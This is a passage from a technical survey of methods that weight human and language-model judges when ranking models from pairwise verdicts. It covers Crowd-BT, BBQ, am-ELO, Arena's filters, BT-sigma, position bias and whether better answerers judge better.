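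Equal weighting can still produce the right order when judges differ in reliability. Suppose the scaling form is correct, every γ is positive, and each judge sees every pair equally often. A stronger candidate then has a better chance than a weaker one of beating any given opponent, whoever the judge is, so equal weighting finds the right order with enough verdicts. In that case, weighting by reliability only reduces the number of verdicts needed.

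### Scale, sign and contrary judges

The scaling form depends only on the products γ_k × (s_i − s_j). Doubling every score and halving every γ leaves all the predicted verdicts unchanged, and so does adding the same number to every score. Multiplying every score and every γ by −1 also leaves the predictions unchanged, but it reverses the ranking and makes every good judge appear to prefer the worse model.

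Xu and colleagues prove that no other changes preserve the predictions, provided at least two candidates have different scores. If all the scores were equal, every judge would be equally likely to choose either candidate in a pair, so the verdicts would contain no information about γ.

The scale is only a convention. Xu and colleagues make the scores add up to 0 and the parameters multiply to 1. The choice of sign matters much more. Suppose three judges usually prefer A to B and a fourth usually prefers B to A. The model fits these verdicts equally well if A is better and the fourth judge is contrary, or if B is better and the other three are. The researcher has to choose between these explanations using an assumption from outside the data.

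Xu and colleagues require every γ to be positive, so a contrary judge gets a γ near zero and has almost no influence.

If the estimated reliability can be negative, the ranking model reverses the verdicts of a judge who usually disagrees with the others. This recovers useful data if the judge misunderstood the instructions and always clicked the worse answer. But the judge may instead have unusual taste. If most people on a panel prefer long answers and one prefers short ones, the model may count that person's votes for short answers as votes for long ones.

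Crowd-BT has the same ambiguity, since reversing all the scores and replacing each η with 1 − η leaves the predictions unchanged. Its objective can also have several maxima, unlike that of a plain Bradley-Terry fit, so the result can depend on the starting point. Chen and colleagues start with η = 1 for every judge, then alternate between fitting the scores with each η fixed and fitting each η with the scores fixed.

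They tested this on simulated data, with 100 judges giving 4,000 verdicts on 100 items. They also tried starting each η from the judge's accuracy on five pairs whose correct order was known. The table shows the share of item pairs that each method put in the right order:

| Judges' average accuracy | Equal weighting | Crowd-BT, starting from η = 1 | Crowd-BT, starting from five known pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
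| 0.909 | 0.882 | 0.899 | 0.899 |
| 0.667 | 0.800 | 0.869 | 0.869 |
| 0.500 | 0.542 | 0.849 | 0.850 |
| 0.333 | 0.171 | 0.109 | 0.897 |

When most judges were contrary, Crowd-BT made the ranking worse than equal weighting did, because it started from a ranking that leaned the wrong way and then gave more weight to the judges who agreed with that ranking. Five known pairs were enough to correct this. The result at 0.500 probably involved some luck. Good and contrary judges were equally common there, and the equal-weight ranking happened to lean slightly toward the correct order, but it could have leaned the other way with another random panel.

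### Crowd-BT and BBQ with human judges

Chen and colleagues also tested Crowd-BT on real verdicts. They asked 624 people which of two texts was harder to read and collected 12,728 comparisons of 491 documents. Each document already had a reading level from 1 to 12. At each method's best setting, Crowd-BT put 69.8% of document pairs in the right order, compared with 68.2% for equal weighting and 68.6% for an earlier model. Like the scaling form, the earlier model treats some judges as noisier than others.

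The gain of 1.6 points over equal weighting is small, but Crowd-BT led at all five settings tested. These judges were mostly good, so there was little to correct. They also gave only about 20 verdicts each on average, which is little data for estimating a parameter.

The estimates can also guide the collection of verdicts. Chen and colleagues' active version chooses the next pair and the next judge together, and uses some questions to check which judges are reliable. It reached 90% of the best accuracy with 3% of the verdicts. In simulations, skipping those checks gave a fast start but a worse final ranking, because too many pairs went to bad judges.

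*Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer, 2025) introduced BBQ, a model in which a judge follows Bradley-Terry with probability q and otherwise picks at random instead of flipping the verdict. This is equivalent to Crowd-BT with η = (1 + q)/2. Since q can't be negative, BBQ doesn't allow for contrary judges and has no sign ambiguity.

BBQ weights each verdict by the estimated probability that it is informed rather than random. Suppose a judge gives informed verdicts with probability q = 0.6, and the current scores give A a 90% chance against B. An informed verdict for A has a probability of 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, and a random one 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so a verdict for A gets a weight of 0.54/0.74 = 0.73. A verdict for B gets 0.06/0.26 = 0.23. The algorithm then updates the scores with these weights and sets each judge's q close to the average weight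 of that judge's verdicts. A prior on q prevents extreme values when a judge has given only a few verdicts.

Aczel and colleagues compared BBQ with equal weighting and with a Crowd-BT program from Google. One data set, HUMAINE, has over 100,000 human comparisons of language models. Another has human comparisons of compressed images, with and without a screening test for the judges' eyesight and screens. The references were HUMAINE's public leaderboard and the official ranking of an image compression contest. The researchers resampled the judges many times and recorded how often each method put the reference winner first:

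| Data | Equal weighting | Crowd-BT | BBQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| HUMAINE | 97.4% | 82.7% | 98.5% |
| Images, screened judges | 98.9% | 97.2% | 99.9% |
| Images, all judges | 75.3% | 85.5% | 99.3% |

When the panel included unscreened judges, weighting greatly affected which item came first but barely changed the overall order. With all the image judges included, Kendall's correlation with the reference was 0.921 for all three methods. On HUMAINE it was 0.903 for BBQ and 0.902 for equal weighting, so the gain for ranking language models was negligible.

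Crowd-BT's poor result on HUMAINE shows that estimating reliability can also make results worse. Aczel and colleagues attribute Crowd-BT's weakness on the image data to having fewer than 40 verdicts from each person. Two of the three researchers worked for Mabyduck, which sells this kind of evaluation and paid for the image study.

Researchers still use both approaches as baselines. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) compares Crowd-BT with models that estimate each judge's noise level when combining crowdsourced comparisons.

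### am-ELO and the voters of Chatbot Arena

Liu and colleagues applied the scaling form to people voting on Chatbot Arena. Despite its name, am-ELO doesn't update ratings match by match. It finds the ratings R and voter abilities θ that maximise the sum, over all votes, of

W × ln σ(θ_k × (R_i − R_j)) + (1 − W) × ln σ(θ_k × (R_j − R_i))

W is 1 if voter k preferred model i, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the voter preferred model j. The ability θ_k corresponds to γ_k.

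am-ELO allows negative abilities. A vote for model i from a voter with a negative ability lowers i's rating, so the fit counts the vote in reverse. To settle the sign, Liu and colleagues make the abilities add up to 1, on the assumption that most people vote responsibly. Strictly, the constraint requires the positive abilities to outweigh the negative ones in total. A few very consistent contrary voters could therefore outweigh a larger number of honest but inconsistent ones.

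The proposed system also filters voters twice. Before the fit, it sets aside voters with too few votes, who can return after casting more. After the fit, it warns or excludes voters whose ability is negative or below a threshold. Liu and colleagues also suggest rewarding voters in proportion to their ability. Because ability measures agreement with the overall ranking, this would encourage voters to guess what others prefer.

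The original set had 33,000 conversations from 13,000 internet addresses. The first filter kept only people with at least 50 votes, which left 42 voters and 4,321 votes on 20 models. The results therefore describe unusually active users, and am-ELO can't estimate the typical visitor's ability.

On these votes, am-ELO fitted better than a plain Bradley-Terry fit, as a model with 42 extra parameters should. Its advantage in predicting votes was small:

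| Method | Mean squared error (lower is better) | AUC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Elo, averaged over 1,000 shuffles | 0.1238 | 0.7492 |
| Bradley-Terry fit | 0.1234 | 0.7503 |
| am-ELO | 0.1208 | 0.7581 |

AUC is the chance that a method gives a higher predicted probability to a match the model won than to one it lost, so guessing scores 0.5. The gain of 0.008 over the plain fit is about as large as the reported margin of ±0.007. The three rankings were also very similar, apart from a few models of nearly equal strength.

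In the stability test, Liu and colleagues ran the fit from five random starting points, with and without the sign constraint. With the constraint, all five runs produced the same order. Without it, two runs produced one order and three produced its exact reverse.

They then corrupted the votes of up to half the voters in four ways. One turned every vote into a tie, another reversed each win, a third, called "random", turned each win into either a tie or a loss, and the last mixed these three. Apart from the all-ties case, which barely affected any method, am-ELO's ranking changed about 30% as much as the other methods' rankings. am-ELO also identified the corrupted voters with an F1 score of about 0.90 at a threshold of 0 and up to 0.95 at 0.005.

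This is good evidence that am-ELO can catch contrary voters, but it doesn't test people who click at random. In the "random" condition, the original winner never keeps its win, so these voters tend to vote against the better model. Someone who votes at random would have an ability near zero, and about half of such voters would land above zero by chance. The threshold of 0.005 might catch some of that half, but it is only about a fifth of the average ability, which is 1/42, or 0.024, for 42 voters.

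None of these tests measures whether the weighted ranking is closer to human opinion. The prediction test measures only how well the model fits the votes of the same 42 people. The corruption test compares each ranking with the one from the uncorrupted votes, so a method could do well by producing the same wrong ranking with and without corruption. A better test would fit the ratings with and without judge abilities on one group of voters, then check which ranking better predicts the votes of another group.

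### What the public arena does today

Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena, then LMArena) describes filters for voters in its own documents, but no voter weights. According to its *FAQ*, the ratings come from a Bradley-Terry fit, and only votes cast while the models are anonymous count. People may vote as often as they like, so someone who votes 500 times has far more influence than someone who votes once.

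According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the site added a filter on September 17, 2025 to exclude people who vote arbitrarily. The filter removes the votes of users with "statistically anomalous voting patterns", but the entry gives no criteria for identifying them. In January 2026, Arena began applying its filters more consistently, and the rankings changed very little. The entries up to October 26, 2026 contain no mention of weights for individual voters.

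LMArena published its ranking code with an example fit that used only the names of the two models and the winner. Ameli and colleagues, who extended the arena's model to handle ties better, start from the number of wins, losses and ties for each pair of models. These data don't identify voters, so a model fitted to them can't estimate each voter's reliability.

Arena's weights correct for how often models appear, not for how reliable judges are. LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025) describes giving less weight to common match-ups and more to rare ones, so that new or retired models with few votes are treated fairly. It also describes two filters on conversations. One limits repeated prompts and removes about 10% of votes. The other removes conversations in which the user tried to make a model reveal its identity, which account for under 4% of votes.

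In May 2026, Arena added terms to the Bradley-Terry fit to correct two biases in votes from ordinary chats that the site had turned into comparisons. People favoured the model on the left, and models had an advantage if a model from the same company had written the earlier part of the chat. Neither correction gives one voter more weight than another.

Arena doesn't explain why it filters voters but doesn't weight them. One reason may be that few people vote often enough. In the 2023 data, only 42 people had cast at least 50 votes, the minimum Liu and colleagues required. A filter can remove the clearest cases of arbitrary voting without estimating a precise weight for everyone else.

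## Tests of estimated reliability with panels of model judges

Unlike most Arena voters, a model judge can give thousands of verdicts, which makes its reliability easier to estimate. Two papers at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, fitted a discrimination parameter to each judge on a panel of models and compared the results with human opinion. Xu and colleagues ranked language models. *Who can we trust?* (Qian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) ranked summaries and chat replies.

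### Judging Chatbot Arena again with models

Xu and colleagues took pairs of answers from early Chatbot Arena data and had ten language models judge them in place of the human voters. The judges saw the question and two anonymous answers, then chose one or declared a tie, without explaining why. The data set has about 10,000 comparisons. Xu and colleagues used the verdicts to rank 20 models twice, once estimating a discrimination parameter for each judge and once weighting the judges equally, and compared both rankings with a Bradley-Terry ranking from human votes.

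Spearman's correlation with the human ranking was 0.970 with equal weighting and 0.996 with judge parameters. For 20 models, this means the sum of squared rank differences fell from 40 to 6. Three swaps between neighbours could produce a sum of 6, so the weighted ranking is very close to the human one. Equal weighting already did well, so there was less room for improvement than the panel's range of quality might suggest.

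The paper draws attention to GPT-4, which moved from third place to first. Its weighted score is 0.728 and Claude-v1's is 0.725, a lead that corresponds to winning 50.1% of comparisons. Each score has a 95% interval more than 0.4 wide, so the two models are effectively tied. The change at the top also explains little of the better correlation. Putting GPT-4 ahead of the two Claude models can reduce the sum of squared differences by at most 6, out of a total reduction of 34. Most of the gain must come from further down, where several models moved two or three places:

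| Candidate | Place with equal weighting | Place with judge parameters |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3 | 1 |
| WizardLM-13B | 8 | 6 |
| MPT-7B-Chat | 15 | 12 |
| RWKV-4-Raven-14B | 11 | 14 |
| OASST-Pythia-12B | 17 | 15 |
| ChatGLM-6B | 14 | 16 |

Some of the paper's other arguments for weighting don't hold up. Its table shows Vicuna-13B ahead of Vicuna-7B in both fits, although Xu and colleagues write that the equal-weight fit reverses their scores. Both fits also put Koala, Alpaca, Dolly and LLaMA in the same order as the original Arena paper, a match that Xu and colleagues point out only for the weighted ranking. On MT-Bench, the two fits give the same order for the five models listed. The case for weighting therefore rests mainly on the Arena correlation, which comes from one data set and is reported without a margin of error.

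### What the interval widths measure

Xu and colleagues also argue that weighting makes scores more precise. On the Arena data, including judge parameters narrowed the average 95% interval by 5%, from 0.278 to 0.264. On a larger data set of their own, with 45 candidates, 18 judges and 36,000 comparisons, the average width fell from 0.211 to 0.185.

These interval widths aren't directly comparable, because the two fits use different scales. The judge parameters have to multiply to 1, so a judge with a parameter near zero pushes the others up, and the candidates' scores shrink to compensate. On the Arena data, the weighted scores cover a range of 1.31 and the unweighted ones 1.93. The average interval is therefore 20% of the range with weighting and 14% without it. On the larger data set, the figures are 10.1% and 9.5%. By this measure, weighting made the intervals wider in both cases.

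That doesn't mean weighting makes the order less certain. In the weighted Arena fit, the interval is 0.12 wide for Koala-13B, whose score is close to zero, but 0.43 for GPT-4 and 0.38 for LLaMA-13B, which are at the two ends of the ranking. This pattern suggests that much of the width comes from uncertainty about the overall scale. A change in scale would stretch or shrink all the scores together without changing their order. Intervals for the difference between two candidates would be more useful. The paper's theory provides them, but its ranking tables only give intervals for single scores.

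### "More confidently wrong"

More data can also make the results of equal weighting "more confidently wrong". Suppose a panel has a sharp judge with γ = 4 and a blunt one with γ = 0.25, and candidate A is 1 point ahead of B. The sharp judge prefers A 98% of the time and the blunt one 56%, so A wins 77% of comparisons overall. An equal-weight Bradley-Terry fit converts 77% into a lead of 1.22. After 100 verdicts, the 95% interval is about 0.75 to 1.69, which includes the true lead. After 10,000 verdicts, the estimate is still 1.22, but the interval has narrowed to 1.17 to 1.27 and no longer includes the true lead.

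Xu and colleagues showed this with simulated panels ranging from 10 candidates and 5 judges to 100 candidates and 20 judges. They drew the true scores and judge parameters at random, generated verdicts from their own model and repeated each setting 500 times. The judge-aware intervals contained the true score about 95% of the time, as they should. The equal-weight intervals contained it less often, and their coverage fell further as the number of verdicts grew.

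However, equal weighting can still rank the models correctly even though the simulation shows that it gets their scores wrong. If A were 3 points ahead in the example, equal weighting would estimate a lead of 1.66, which is far too small but still larger than its estimate for a 1-point lead. The simulation spread judges and pairs almost evenly, and with that design equal weighting finds the right order given enough verdicts. *RankJudge* notes a related property of its own Bradley-Terry fit, which ranks judges by their number of wins when every judge faces every test item.

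The ranking can be wrong when some candidates get sharper judges than others. Suppose A is 1 point better than C and B is 2 points better. If only the sharp judge compares A with C, A wins 98% of the time. If only the blunt judge compares B with C, B wins 62% of the time. An equal-weight fit then ranks A above B, and more verdicts from the same judges would make this wrong ranking look more certain. A fit with judge parameters can correct it if the judges also share enough other pairs to estimate how sharp each one is. The simplest protection is to have every judge compare every pair equally often.

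### Small panels compared with the full panel

Two further tests use the 45-candidate data set, which has no human votes. In the first, Xu and colleagues kept the verdicts of eight judges, two they had picked as strong and six as weaker. The resulting rankings had a Spearman correlation with a weighted fit to all the data of 0.832 with equal weighting and 0.921 with judge parameters.

The reference ranking comes from the same method as the weighted ranking, but an unweighted reference would probably have given a similar result. The weighted and unweighted rankings of the full data are nearly identical, with a Spearman correlation of 0.995, calculated from the published table. Weighting therefore helps a small, mostly weak panel reproduce the ranking of a large one. The test does not measure whether the large panel agrees with people, and the reference ranking is partly based on the eight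 judges' own verdicts.

Giving each of 18 judges a separate parameter barely changed the full ranking. No candidate moved by more than four places, and the top two stayed the same. Weighting mattered much more when six of eight judges were weak.

The fit gave the highest parameters to the two judges chosen as strong, Kimi K2 Thinking Turbo (3.51) and Moonshot v1 128k (2.91). But Qwen3-235B, one of the six supposedly weaker judges, was close behind at 2.84. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B had the lowest parameter, 0.046, which left it with practically no influence.

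The second test used random subsets of 4 to 16 judges and varied the number of comparisons. It compared each fit's scores with those from the same fit on the full data, so it measured how quickly the results stabilised. The weighted fit needed fewer comparisons than the unweighted fit to approach its full-data scores. Adding judges helped when there were many comparisons, but could make the ranking worse when there were few, because each judge in a larger panel gave fewer verdicts.

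Model size was a poor guide to a judge's estimated reliability. On MT-Bench, Qwen2.5-7B had an estimate of 1.80, while DeepSeek's chat model, with 671 billion parameters, had 1.13. Most judges had similar estimates on MT-Bench and UltraFeedback, a collection of instructions with rated answers, but Llama 4 Scout went from 0.09 on the first to 0.80 on the second. Reusing the weights from one data set on the other would have given that judge a very different weight from a fresh fit.

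### Position bias can look like poor judgement

Position bias can also lower a judge's discrimination parameter. In *OSCAR*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the 45-candidate data and found that some judges strongly preferred whichever answer came first. Among the eight judges in the mixed panel, those with a stronger preference almost always had a lower parameter (a Spearman correlation of −0.98).

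Showing each pair in both orders and averaging doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a judge would have γ = 1 without position bias, but picks the first of two equally good answers 90% of the time. An answer that is 1 point better wins 96% of the time when it comes first and 23% when it comes second. The average is 60%, compared with 73% for an unbiased judge. Averaging has removed the preference for the first answer, but the judge now appears to respond weakly to quality. For closely matched answers, the fitted parameter is approximately

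fitted γ = true γ × (1 − D²)

where D is the share of equally good pairs on which the judge picks the first answer, minus the share on which it picks the second. Here D is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the fitted value is only 36% of the true one.

Liu and colleagues checked this formula by estimating position effects on 594 questions and refitting the judge parameters on 198 others. For 15 judges, the observed reduction closely matched the predicted one, with a correlation of 0.99 on a logarithmic scale. Their remedy adds a position term for each judge to the ranking model. The full version also has terms for answer length and for each judge's tendency to favour its own model family.

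A position-biased judge should get less weight even if the model accounts for position perfectly, because position decides many of its verdicts. When two answers are nearly equal, each verdict from the judge in the example carries 36% as much information as one from an unbiased judge. A fit without a position term treats the verdict as if it carried only 13% as much (0.36 squared).

The correction also can't help every judge. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B picked the first answer more than 99% of the time when it saw the same pair in both orders. In the test on separate questions, its parameter was zero even after the correction. So few of its verdicts depend on content that there is almost no data for estimating its judgement.

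On MT-Bench, the judge-aware fit without position terms ranked Claude-v1 first. Adding the terms put GPT-4 first and made the ranking match the one from human votes. Xu and colleagues' published MT-Bench results don't show this mistake because they leave out Claude-v1. Across four data sets, position terms also reduced the error in predicting new verdicts by 14% to 23%, but part of that gain comes from predicting which side a biased judge will pick.

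### Soft and hard verdicts

Qian and colleagues' method, BT-sigma, gets more information from each judge by using soft verdicts. A language model asked to answer "A" or "B" assigns a probability to each letter before it chooses. A soft verdict keeps those probabilities, while a hard verdict keeps only the choice. If two judges give A a 55% chance and a third gives it 5%, A wins by two hard verdicts to one, but its average probability is about 38%, which puts B ahead.

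Qian and colleagues use soft verdicts in a Bradley-Terry fit by replacing the usual 1 or 0 for each comparison with the judge's probability, averaged over the two display orders. Fitting several judges' soft verdicts with equal weight gives the same result as averaging their probabilities and fitting once. BT-sigma adds a parameter σ for each judge and divides the score difference by it, so 1/σ is the judge's discrimination parameter. The method in this form needs the probabilities of individual words, so it only works with models that provide them.

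When Qian and colleagues fitted each judge separately, hard verdicts often gave a ranking closer to the human one than soft verdicts did, because some models' probabilities were inconsistent from pair to pair. In a panel, soft verdicts usually did better, presumably because some of these errors cancelled out.

### What judge parameters added

The panel had eight open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, including Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They judged two main data sets with human scores. SummEval has 16 summaries for each of 100 news articles, and Topical-Chat has six replies for each of 60 conversations. Each judge compared every pair in both orders on four qualities, such as coherence and fluency. The table gives the average Spearman correlation with the human scores, multiplied by 100:

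| Method | SummEval | Topical-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging of probabilities | 45.2 | 54.6 |
| Equal-weight Bradley-Terry, hard verdicts | 47.3 | 57.3 |
| Equal-weight Bradley-Terry, soft verdicts | 49.4 | 58.5 |
| Crowd-BT | 48.4 | |
| Judge parameters, hard verdicts | 48.3 | 60.2 |
| Judge parameters, soft verdicts (BT-sigma) | 50.5 | 59.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B alone, better of its two fits | 50.4 | 63.7 |

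On SummEval, BT-sigma gained 5.3 points over plain averaging. An equal-weight fit to soft verdicts accounted for 4.2 of those points, and the judge parameters added only 1.1. On Topical-Chat, the equal-weight fit gained 3.9 points and the judge parameters added 1.4. Qian and colleagues tested statistical significance only against plain averaging, so it is unclear how much of the gain from the judge parameters is due to chance.

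The SummEval gain came mostly from coherence, where the correlation rose from 53.9 to 57.4. Gemma was by far the best judge of coherence, scoring about 61 alone, while no other judge scored more than 52. Giving Gemma more weight helped, though the panel still did worse than Gemma alone. On factual consistency, where several judges were about equally good, the weights slightly reduced the correlation, from 47.9 to 47.5. They also lowered the correlation for coherence in Topical-Chat by a point.

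Overall, the weighted panel matched Gemma on SummEval but did clearly worse on Topical-Chat. The panel could still be useful to someone without human labels, who wouldn't know that Gemma was the best judge. But anyone who can get a small set of labels might do better to look for one good judge than to weight eight of mixed quality.

BT-sigma compared well with temperature scaling, a method that uses labels to adjust how extreme each judge's probabilities are until they match how often people agree with the judge. Qian and colleagues set these adjustments on the test data, which should favour temperature scaling, but it still averaged only 50.2 on SummEval and 58.4 on Topical-Chat.

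In a third data set, NovelEval, judges decide which passages are relevant to a question. BT-sigma scored 46.9, compared with 45.3 for the equal-weight soft fit and about the same for Gemma alone. This result is less reliable because it covers only 7 of the 21 questions and leaves out those where the panel failed. Qian and colleagues removed the other questions because plain averaging had almost no correlation with the human ranking on them.

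They also tried smaller panels on Topical-Chat. With two judges, BT-sigma scored 53.0 and the equal-weight soft fit scored 50.9. With three, both scored about 59. A model with judge parameters, fitted to hard verdicts, scored 63.5 with three judges and 60.2 with all eight. They tried only one selection of judges for each panel size, so these differences probably depend more on which judges were in the panel than on how many there were.

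### Cycle rates as a sign of quality

The learned parameters tended to be higher for better judges. On SummEval, 1/σ had a Pearson correlation of 0.72 with how well each judge's own ranking matched the human scores, and on Topical-Chat the correlation was 0.67. With eight judges, a correlation has to reach about 0.71 to be significant at the 5% level. One very weak judge, Llama-3.2-3B, may also account for much of the SummEval correlation, since it scored below 18 while the others scored between 26 and 47.

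The parameters tracked the judges' freedom from cycles more closely. Qian and colleagues' cycle rate is

number of cycles / number of possible triples

The correlation between 1/σ and one minus this rate was 0.90 on SummEval and 0.93 on Topical-Chat. This makes sense because a single list of scores can't reproduce a cycle, so the fit treats a judge with many cycles as noisy. A quick check before any ranking could be to count each judge's cycles and look more closely at the judges with the most.

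However, the cycle rate seems to include position bias. The average rate for engagingness on Topical-Chat was 0.44, which is impossible if every pair has one winner. Six replies form 20 triples, and at most 8 of them can be cycles, a rate of 0.40. The count must therefore use verdicts from before the two display orders were averaged. A judge that always picks the first answer, regardless of content, would then produce a cycle by choosing A when shown A followed by B, B when shown B followed by C, and C when shown C followed by A.

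So the high correlation may partly reflect position bias, which lowers the fitted parameter, as Liu and colleagues describe in *OSCAR*. Counting cycles after averaging the two orders would separate the two problems. Even then, a low cycle rate wouldn't guarantee good judgement. A judge that always prefers the longer answer never produces a cycle, and a consistent but biased majority can still determine the ranking.

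### Weights that vary by question or topic

Using a single weight per judge assumes that the judge is equally reliable on every quality, such as coherence or fluency. Qian and colleagues instead gave each judge a separate parameter for each quality. On SummEval, this raised the average correlation with human judgments from 50.5 to 50.6, and the gain on Topical-Chat was similarly small. They concluded that one parameter per judge is usually enough.

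Xu and colleagues let each judge's reliability parameter vary with the length of the question. Some judges appeared more reliable on long questions and others on short ones, but the ranking of 45 candidates hardly changed. Its Spearman correlation with the original ranking was 0.9996, equivalent to three swaps between adjacent candidates. The study had no human votes to show whether those swaps were improvements.

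Both extensions change how sharply a judge distinguishes between candidates, but assume that all judges share the same order of quality. *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) allows judges to disagree about that order. Each judge's score for a candidate is the panel's consensus score multiplied by the judge's sensitivity, plus a term for the judge's particular preferences.

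Yu and colleagues give the example of a coding task with three judges. Answer A is correct but terse, while answer B is polished but has a fatal bug. A coding expert prefers A 62% of the time, but two generalists each prefer it only 15% of the time. Pooling the verdicts gives A a 31% chance of being preferred, and collecting more verdicts makes B's lead more certain. Discrimination parameters don't help, because all three judges respond equally strongly to the consensus. Their model reports the consensus for B and the expert's preference for A separately.

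That is useful for finding disagreements, but to decide which judge to trust, someone still has to know that the first judge is the expert on code. Yu and colleagues also outline a version with separate sensitivities for each topic. On four real data sets, they report that their model is better at predicting verdicts held back from the fit, especially on close pairs, though this doesn't measure agreement with people.

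*JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) tests estimated reliability directly against human judgments. Its judges score each text instead of comparing pairs, so the results may not carry over fully to pairwise rankings. For each text, a small neural network takes the probabilities that six judges assign to the possible scores and gives each judge a weight. A judge that puts nearly all its probability on a 4 can therefore get a different weight from one that splits it between 3 and 5. The network learns these weights from human scores, which BT-sigma does not need.

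The test covered summaries, dialogue, reasoning, translation and general helpfulness, under ten combinations of data set and scoring scale. The average Spearman correlation with human scores was:

| Weights | Correlation with people |
|---|---|
| Equal | 0.304 |
| Unequal, but the same for every text | 0.341 |
| Different for each text | 0.383 |
| Best single judge for each test | 0.341 |

Varying the judges' weights by text produced a large and statistically significant gain of 0.079 over equal weights. But nearly half of that gain came from using fixed unequal weights, which were also set using human labels. Varying the weights by text added a further 0.043, with a 95% interval from −0.001 to 0.085. After the researchers added six more tests, the average gain over fixed weights was 0.025, and varying weights did better in only 9 of the 16 tests.

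The equal-weight baseline may also be unusually weak. It multiplies the judges' probabilities, so one judge that gives the correct score a probability near zero can sharply lower the panel's probability for that score. Averaging the probabilities would limit this effect.

On Topical-Chat, fixed weights did better than varying weights. On translations scored from 1 to 5, the weighted panel's correlation was 0.038. Keeping only the two best judges and retraining the network raised it to 0.165, so removing judges helped more than adjusting their weights.

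Learned weights can also fail to make use of a good judge. The researchers added COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality, to a panel of three models scoring translations from 1 to 10. COMET alone had a correlation of 0.433 with human scores. The enlarged panel's correlation was 0.393 with equal weights, but only 0.162 with weights chosen separately for each text.

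## Whether models that answer better also judge better

Peer Rank, PiCO and EigenBench infer how well a model judges from how well it does as a candidate, whereas JudgeMoE learns its weights from human scores and BT-sigma estimates them from the judges' verdicts. Peer Rank assumes that better contestants are "more fit to evaluate and compare answers". EigenBench assumes that models that follow a constitution more closely are also better at judging whether others follow it.

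The strong form of the assumption is that models rank in the same order as judges as they do as candidates. Weighting can work with a weaker form, in which better candidates tend to be more accurate judges. But this correlation has to hold on the task at hand and among the judges on the panel. A correlation across models of very different strength is little use for a panel of eight models that are almost equally good.

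PiCO can't provide evidence for either form. Its optimiser sets the judges' weights to correlate with the candidates' scores, so a high final correlation shows only that the optimiser worked.

### The judges in the Peer Rank study

Li and colleagues measured the accuracy of three of their five judges. For the first two tasks, the Vicuna questions and 140 long-form questions, the table gives how often each judge agreed with the human preference. The last column gives each judge's Spearman correlation with human scores on the SummEval news summaries.

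| Judge | Share of the weight | Vicuna questions | Long-form questions | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 48.8% | 64.3% | 72.9% | 0.293 |
| Claude-1 | 37.7% | 60.7% | 67.1% | 0.234 |
| GPT-3.5 | about 5% | 62.1% | 57.9% | 0.262 |

Claude-1 came second as a candidate on the Vicuna questions but was the least accurate of the three judges, so the strong form fails in the study that introduced Peer Rank. It fails narrowly, because Claude-1 was only 1.4 points less accurate than GPT-3.5. If the test covered all ten pairs of models on all 80 questions, each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.7 points.

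On the long-form questions, the models ranked in the same order as judges and as candidates, and Claude-1 beat GPT-3.5 by nine points. On the summaries, Claude-1 was last again. GPT-4 had the highest Spearman correlation there, but its Kendall correlation was lower than GPT-3.5's (0.233 against 0.251).

The results barely support the weak form of the claim that models that answer better also judge better. On the Vicuna questions, the average accuracy of GPT-4, Claude-1 and GPT-3.5 as judges is 62.7% with Peer Rank's weights and 62.4% with equal weights. Giving GPT-4 extra weight raised the average, but most of that gain was lost because Claude-1 had much more weight than GPT-3.5, which was the more accurate judge of the two.

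### Questions with one right answer

The assumption that models that answer better also judge better is most plausible when a judge has to work out the answer itself. *Competence, Not Accuracy* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) models a judge that answers the question itself and approves another answer if the two match. Each question has k possible answers. The judge finds the right one with probability c, and otherwise is equally likely to choose any of the k − 1 wrong answers.

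Now show this judge one right answer and one wrong one. It picks the right answer if its own solution is right, which has probability c. It picks the wrong answer if its own mistake happens to be the same one, which has probability (1 − c)/(k − 1). Otherwise neither answer matches and it has to guess. Its accuracy is therefore

1/2 + (c × k − 1) / (2 × (k − 1))

With four options, a judge that solves 25% of the questions is right on 50% of the pairs, which is no better than guessing. One that solves 60% is right on 73%, and one that solves 90% is right on 93%. Accuracy on pairs always rises with c, so in this model the strong form holds exactly.

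A model that answers better can judge worse when judges and candidates share mistakes. If c is the share of questions the judge solves and ρ is the chance that its solution matches a wrong answer, its accuracy is (1 + c − ρ)/2. A judge that solves 70% of the questions but has a ρ of 0.25 is right on 72.5% of the pairs, while one that solves 60% and has a ρ of 0.1 is right on 75%.

The model also doesn't cover tasks where checking is easier than solving, for instance because a rubric sets the standard or a wrong unit reveals the mistake. In tests on real answers, Chen and colleagues found that judges performed at chance on research mathematics, where they could solve very few problems, but were usable on factual questions and graduate science.

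Older results mostly fit this picture. In *JudgeBench* (2024), which introduced the benchmark, GPT-4o solved 54.6% of the underlying problems and picked the correct answer in 56.6% of the pairs. Coding was the exception. GPT-4o solved 73.8% of the coding problems but judged only 59.5% of the pairs correctly, and the other models tested were also better at solving coding problems than at judging answers to them.

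*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compared answering and judging accuracy in eleven open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each judge compared its own answers with those of seven other models, and only pairs with exactly one correct answer counted. The Pearson correlation between the two accuracies was 0.795 on mathematics, 0.708 on factual questions and 0.899 on code.

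These figures are high, but the design produces part of the correlation. Every pair includes the judge's own answer, so a judge that answers well could score well by always voting for itself. Against a rival that is right half the time, with independent mistakes, a model that answers 80% of the questions correctly would get 80% of these pairs right by always picking its own answer, and one that answers 40% correctly would get 40%. Judges with no judging skill could therefore show a perfect correlation. A cleaner test would leave out each judge's own answers.

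In *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025), eleven judges marked single answers from three other, weaker models as correct or incorrect on 21 tasks. The judges that answered better generally judged better too.

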